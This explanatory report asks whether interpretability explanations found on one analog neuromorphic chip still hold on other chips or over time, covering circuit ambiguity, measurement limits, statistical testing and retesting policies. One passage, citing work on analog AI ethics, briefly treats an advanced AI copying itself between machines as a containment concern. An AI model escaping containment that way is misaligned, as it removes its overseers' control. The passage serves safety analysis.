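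The benchmark shows that networks with similar accuracy can have very different performance gaps between groups. On one dataset, the networks classified people's gender, and the researchers compared how often each network correctly identified members of the positive class in different racial groups. The largest gap between groups was 0.4 percentage points for a network with 85.1% accuracy and 16.3 points for another with 83.4% accuracy. Because these networks have different designs, the comparison does not show what would happen to one network on two chips.

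He and colleagues also suggest that strong cues such as skin tone push neurons over their thresholds quickly, while weaker signals about the shape of a face leak away before they add up to a spike. If so, an analog chip whose neurons leak faster than intended should rely more on skin tone. They did not test this by varying the leak, but engineers could on BrainScaleS-2, where each neuron's leak is adjustable.

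### Several correct explanations of one network

Even if researchers compared two chips directly and found different explanations, differences between the chips might not be the cause. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that one small network can have thousands of incompatible explanations that all pass the usual tests.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit within it. When each circuit was run on its own, with the rest of the network removed, 85 gave the right answer every time. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations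 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' internal variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the number of valid circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, so training for robustness may not remove the ambiguity.

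These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently. But they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

This makes it risky to explain each chip separately and then compare the explanations. If two researchers study identical copies of the XOR network and each picks one of the 85 valid circuits at random, they will choose different circuits about 99% of the time. Real methods don't choose at random, but mismatch is a plausible cause of a difference between chips only if that difference is larger than the one between repeated analyses of the same chip.

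The test of transfer used so far avoids part of this problem because it fixes the explanation and the matching of neurons to roles before moving to chip B. But the choice of circuit on chip A can still affect the result. If mismatch on chip B breaks 60 of the 85 circuits, a researcher who started with one of the other 25 will report success, while most others will report failure.

Methods used on larger networks are also sensitive to choices unrelated to hardware. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits found in a language model change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Duan cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that many methods include a component only if its effect exceeds a threshold.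 With a 5% threshold, a connection whose effect is 5.1% on chip A and 4.9% on chip B appears only in chip A's circuit diagram. Temporal noise could produce the same discrepancy between two runs on a single analog chip.

The type of intervention matters too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. Similarly, a researcher might silence a neuron on chip A and conclude that the network needs it. On chip B, the same neuron might never have worked, and training might have compensated for it. The comparison would then mix a difference between chips with a difference between sudden and permanent loss.

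Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts and helps control what the network does. On this view, several explanations could transfer to chip B and all be useful there. This is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what the chip is really doing, because the explanations can differ on which neurons carry which variable.

Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across different versions of a network. They cite studies of language models in which the algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. This supports the expectation that abstract explanations transfer between chips more easily than detailed ones. It is still difficult to decide whether two networks share an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations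 Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that strict causal abstraction gives only a yes-or-no answer, and argues that researchers need other frameworks as well.

### Could analog hardware make networks easier to understand?

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that the right kind of hardware could help interpretation, whereas in most of the evidence so far, analog hardware is an obstacle to it. They start from the premise that models are easier to understand when their parts are kept separate. For example, a model that predicts a house's price by adding one number for its size and another for its age is easy to explain because each part can be examined alone. Deep networks instead mix many features together, and a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts.

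In their view, current hardware encourages this mixing. Graphics processors exchange huge amounts of data quickly, so designers have little reason to limit the connections between parts of a network. Hardware with slower, narrower connections but more capable nodes would force designers to keep each function in one place.

Seet and colleagues argue mainly by analogy. The closest experimental support they cite comes from a training method that penalises long connections between artificial neurons. It made small networks more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance. But the neurons' positions existed only in software, so the experiment is better evidence about the benefits of local connections than about hardware.

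Seet and colleagues also doubt that analog electronics would make networks more localised. Electronic signals travel just as fast on analog chips as on digital ones, and in their view analog circuits are no more expressive for a given bandwidth. They also concede that noise makes it harder to identify the precise states behind a system's behaviour. They find molecular machines more promising in principle, but nobody can build them yet.

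Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of explainability in *The ethics of analog AI*. The first is being able to trace the exact states and transitions that lead to a result. This is easier in digital systems because their states are discrete and repeatable, while analog states vary continuously and may differ from one run to the next. The second is understanding how a system's modules work together. Analog systems could be explainable in this second sense if designers made them as modular as the brain.

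Their argument about exact states applies more to temporal noise than to mismatch. Mismatch makes states differ between chips, but the states on any one chip can still be traced. Kiener and colleagues touch on mismatch when they warn that human oversight becomes harder if behaviour varies between devices.

The argument for modularity is less specific to analog hardware, since analog chips don't inherently make networks modular and engineers can build modular networks on digital chips too. But modules could be especially useful when researchers want to apply an explanation from one chip to another. They could explain and check each module separately, as with the parts of the tone detector, so mismatch in one module wouldn't necessarily invalidate what they know about the others.

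Differences between chips may also have a benefit. Kiener and colleagues argue that an advanced AI system would be easier to contain on analog machines because copying itself from one to another would be much harder. The differences that would hinder copying also make explanations harder to transfer. Engineers who make chips more alike so that one explanation covers them all would give up some of this protection.

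## Checking an explanation again on each chip and over time

As long as analog chips differ, an explanation that passed its tests on one chip is only a prediction about another chip, or about the same chip a year later. Someone who deploys many chips can check that prediction on all of them, check it on a few and extrapolate, or make a weaker claim that is less likely to fail. How well each option works depends on how much of a running chip a researcher can observe.

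### What a researcher can observe

Spikes are the easiest signal to record, because mixed-signal chips already send them as digital messages. Membrane voltages also show how close a silent neuron came to firing, but they produce far more data. *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Pehle, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) reports that sampling all 512 membrane voltages on BrainScaleS-2 every 2 microseconds produces 2 Gbit per second. The same neurons' spikes need about 0.12 Gbit per second at typical firing rates. At those rates, voltages would fill the system's 512 MiB recording memory in about 2 seconds and spikes in about 35. Two seconds is enough for most tests, since the chip runs a thousand times faster than biology.

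DYNAP-SE2, the successor to DYNAP-SE, lets researchers observe less at once. *DYNAP-SE2* (2023) describes pins that carry the membrane voltage of one neuron per core to an oscilloscope, and 64 on-chip converters that can also measure synaptic and adaptation currents. The software receives the converters' readings as counts over a fixed interval, which give averages rather than the exact course of a signal. Researchers also can't read the settings back from the chip, so the only record of them is in the controlling software. If a stored bit changed by accident, a researcher would have to infer the change from the network's behaviour.

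Software can read back the digital weights on the BrainScaleS systems, but even these need checking. When Schmidt and colleagues repeatedly wrote the same value to the synapse arrays on one BrainScaleS-1 wafer, about 2% of the arrays gave varying results. They excluded those arrays from experiments.

Measuring a signal can change it, as Thompson and Layzell found when some of their probes stopped the tone detector from working. The measuring equipment also adds errors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Analog And Mixed-Signal Chips Resist Adaptive Test* explains that worn or dirty contacts can make a good chip look faulty. Test engineers therefore often use separate connections to apply a voltage and to measure what reaches the chip. On BrainScaleS-1, each chip generates two known voltages, which Schmidt and colleagues use to check that the readout is correct. Without a check like this, a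 researcher could mistake a difference between two converters for a difference between two neurons.

### Testing the explanation on a second chip

This procedure is a proposal, although engineers already use several of its steps for other purposes. Before testing chip B, the researcher writes down the explanation, the physical neuron that plays each role in it, and the method for re-measuring each neuron's range on a new chip. The researcher also saves the weights and calibration targets.

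The next step is to choose the interventions. Chip testers use a similar method called fault injection, in which they deliberately break components and observe the effects. *SpikeFI* (2024) presents a tool that does this in simulated spiking networks. It records the output of every layer in the intact network, introduces faults, and labels each fault critical or benign depending on whether it changes the network's answers. An explanation has to predict more than whether the answers change. It also has to predict which neurons respond to an intervention and by roughly how much. It should predict which interventions have no effect too, because an explanation in which a neuron is irrelevant is wrong if silencing that neuron changes the output.

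It is hard to know when a set of interventions is large enough. Analog test engineers have had the same problem, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that a new standard, IEEE 2427-2025, gives them a consistent way to measure what share of possible defects their tests detect. Explanations have no such standard, but one could simulate the network, alter it in ways that make the explanation false, and count how many of the alterations the interventions detect.

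Repeated trials on chip A show how much the results vary by chance. Suppose an output neuron fires 40 times a second, and the explanation says that neuron P provides most of its drive. Silencing P on chip A lowers the output by 30 spikes per second on average, with a standard deviation of 3 over 20 trials. If chip B is equally noisy and also gets 20 trials, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.95 spikes per second. Differences of up to about 1.9 spikes per second could therefore easily be chance.

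A tolerance of 1.9 would be too strict, however, because it would reject almost any chip with ordinary mismatch. The five chips that Raghav and colleagues tested differed in average accuracy by up to 1.3 points, far more than any one chip varied between runs, yet all five classified the images well. Chance variation sets the smallest useful tolerance, but how large a difference matters depends on the explanation. If P provides most of the drive, silencing it should remove more than 20 of the 40 spikes, so a drop of 25 on chip B would pass.

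A measured drop of 20.5 would be too close to the limit of 20 to show whether chip B passes, because the average of 20 trials is uncertain by about 1.3 in either direction. Test engineers deal with this by adding a guard band, a safety margin inside the limit. Here, chip B would pass above 21.3, fail below 18.7, and need more trials in between. The drawback of guard bands is that they also reject some devices that meet the specification.

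Some measurements need wider tolerances than others. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) repeated one experiment on a BrainScaleS-2 neuron five times with the same settings. The voltages followed a similar course each time and the first spikes lined up well, but the later spike times diverged more and more. A test that compares late spike times would therefore often fail even on the original chip. Where settings shift with every reload, as on BrainScaleS-1, the trials on chip A should include several reloads.

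Testing more interventions also raises the chance that a true explanation fails by accident. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of failing by accident, a chip on which the explanation is true has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Reducing the chance of accidental failure to 0.25% per test lowers this to about 5%, but the tests then need more trials to stay sensitive.

Finally, the researcher runs the same interventions on chip B, at the same temperature and the same time after programming. The researcher cannot pause a BrainScaleS-2 run to change a weight, so each change has to be scheduled in advance. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* describes a controller that issues such commands with a precision of about 10 nanoseconds. The researcher should also check the recordings to confirm that each intervention had its direct effect. If P kept firing when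 it should have been silent, the result is not evidence for or against the explanation.

### How many chips to test

If an explanation fails on a fraction p of all chips, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three chips pass, the upper bound on the share of chips where the explanation is false is 63%, so it could still be false on most chips. The bound would be 45% after five passes, the number of chips Raghav and colleagues used. It falls to about 10% after 30 passes and 1% after 300. One failure among 30 chips raises it from 10% to about 15%. If the researcher revises the explanation after a failure, the count has to start again, because the revised version was made to fit the chips already tested.

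Calculations like this are established practice. AEC-Q100, a qualification standard for chips in cars, typically requires 77 parts to go through a stress test with no failures. According to ZVEI's *Fact Sheet Compendium*, passing shows with 90% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 30,000 per million parts.

The formula assumes that the tested chips are a random sample of all the chips in use. Chips from one wafer may not be, because process variation can shift all of them in the same direction. In the extreme case where all chips on a wafer pass or fail together, 30 passes from one wafer count as a single observation, and the bound is 95% instead of 10%. Real chips vary more than that. Afroz and colleagues found large differences between two chips from the same wafer, but such chips could still share an error in addition to their individual ones.

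Sampling from several production lots (batches of wafers made together) reduces the problem. According to Power Electronic Tips, a related automotive standard requires 77 devices from each of three lots for some tests. Three lots are still a small sample if the lots differ, and according to the article, a one-time qualification doesn't account for later changes in production.

### Replacing some tests with models

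Simulated chips are much cheaper to test than real ones. Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System*, simulate random manufacturing variation but fix the random seed, so that each simulated circuit keeps its own pattern of mismatch. They can then calibrate and test each "virtual instance" as they would a real circuit, before manufacturing the chip. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) describes a simulator for DYNAP-SE that adds mismatch to whole networks.

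A researcher could run an explanation's interventions on 300 virtual chips and discard the explanation early if it failed on many of them. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the 1% bound would apply only to chips that vary as the simulation assumes.

Modelling one particular chip is much harder. Kaiser and colleagues varied seven settings of a single neuron and used 600,000 recordings from it to train a neural network to infer which settings probably produced a given recording. When they loaded the most probable settings, the neuron fired at about the right rate, but its first spike came too early. The recording hardly constrained one of the settings, which controls how much each spike adds to the neuron's adaptation current. Two others were strongly correlated, so different combinations could produce similar recordings. A model can therefore reproduce a neuron's behaviour with the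 wrong parameters.

The recordings for this one neuron add up to 16 minutes of running time. Making the same number for each of the 512 neurons, one after another, would take almost six days, not counting the time to load the settings.

Small errors in the model of each component can also add up across a network. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) estimates that a digital model would have to be accurate to better than 1 mV, or about 0.1%, to train the paper's analog network accurately. Testing a broad explanation should require less precision than training does, but calibrated neurons often differ from their targets by several per cent.

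A good model of one chip is also of little use for predicting how others behave. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026), which concerns chips that compute with light, describes parameters fitted to one device with a relative error of about one in a million. These were less reliable on unseen devices than parameters fitted to 16 sampled devices together. Many rough models are probably more useful than one very accurate model for predicting how an explanation will fare on untested chips.

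### When to test again

Passing a test shows only that the chip, as it was during the test, met the test's criteria. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) states this limit for a digital accelerator that tests itself whenever it loads a new block of weights. An error-free result shows with high certainty that the hardware will compute correctly with that block, but the next block needs its own test. Explanations of analog networks need a similar rule, with more conditions.

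Temperature is the easiest condition to monitor. If an explanation passed tests at 20, 40 and 60 °C and the chip reaches 70 °C, the user should stop relying on the explanation until the chip cools to the tested range or the explanation passes a test at 70 °C. Testing only at the two ends of the range could miss a failure in the middle.

How often to test depends on what is changing. Under the power law for phase-change cells, conductance falls by the same percentage each time the age of the stored value doubles. Tests after an hour, a day and a month would track this drift better than tests at equal intervals. Transistor wear depends on how much each circuit has been used, so a heavily used chip may need testing sooner.

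Researchers should retest an explanation after every recalibration, because recalibration changes the circuits even when it improves accuracy. The BrainScaleS-2 team generates new default calibrations every night, so a researcher who always loads the latest one could be running a slightly different network the day after explaining it. The software lets researchers avoid this by saving and reloading a calibration, but a saved calibration gradually becomes outdated as the chip changes.

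Moving a network to different circuits on the same chip is also a reason to check an explanation again. Schmidt and colleagues test the digital memory of BrainScaleS-1 every night and exclude faulty parts from later experiments. If a newly excluded part contained some of the network's neurons, the software has to place them elsewhere, and the old record of which part plays which role no longer applies.

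Repeating the tests on fixed dates is of little use if a chip keeps learning. A researcher could repeat them once the weights have changed by a certain amount, if the weights can be read from the chip. Alternatively, the researcher could run two or three quick interventions every day and the full set only when one of those results changes. Neither proposal has been tested, and the daily interventions would miss any change that doesn't affect their results.

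### Three policies compared

Companies and laboratories can combine these methods in different ways. The table compares three policies, assuming 20 interventions with 20 trials each.

| Policy | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test every chip | 40 seconds per chip on BrainScaleS-2, about 7 minutes on DYNAP-SE with one-second trials | Later changes, and claims that no intervention tests |
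| Test a random sample and calibrate the rest | 300 tested chips for a 1% bound | Up to 100 failures among 10,000 chips, with no way of knowing which |
| Make only population-level or algorithm-level claims | More neurons per variable, and less detail | Errors shared by a whole group or chip |

The 40 seconds for BrainScaleS-2 assume that each of the 400 trials requires a complete reconfiguration, which takes about 100 milliseconds. Forty seconds per chip is negligible for a laboratory with a dozen chips, which has little reason not to test them all, but it is a long time for a mass-produced chip. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a $10 device with a test budget of 50 cents, or 5% of its price. At 5 cents per second of tester time, 40 seconds would cost $2.

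Chips that test themselves could reduce the time needed to recheck an explanation. The processors on BrainScaleS-2 can calibrate each chip's neurons in about half a minute, however many chips there are, because each chip calibrates itself. The processors could probably run interventions in the same way, but they have easy access only to spike counts and the less precise voltage readings.

Testing a sample is closest to what manufacturers already do. They drop a test only when earlier measurements predict its result well enough. By the same standard, calibration can replace interventions only after someone has shown, on the sampled chips, that it predicts whether the explanation holds. Nobody has published such a comparison. One reason for doubt is that the most accurately tuned of Guo and colleagues' three chips was not the best classifier. The BrainScaleS-2 software records whether each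 calibration reached its target, so an engineer could at least give the full test to every chip that missed a target.

Restricting claims to populations or algorithms takes the fewest resources when the design already uses groups of neurons. For example, Haag and colleagues' network has ten neurons per unit, so describing it at the population level requires no extra hardware. This policy reduces the risk of failure but doesn't measure it, so tests on a sample of chips are still necessary.

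For most large deployments, it is probably best to make population-level claims and test them on chips from many production lots. But if a safety decision depends on what one particular neuron does, the chip making that decision needs its own test, because a 1% bound gives no assurance about an individual chip. The test needs repeating whenever one of the triggers occurs.
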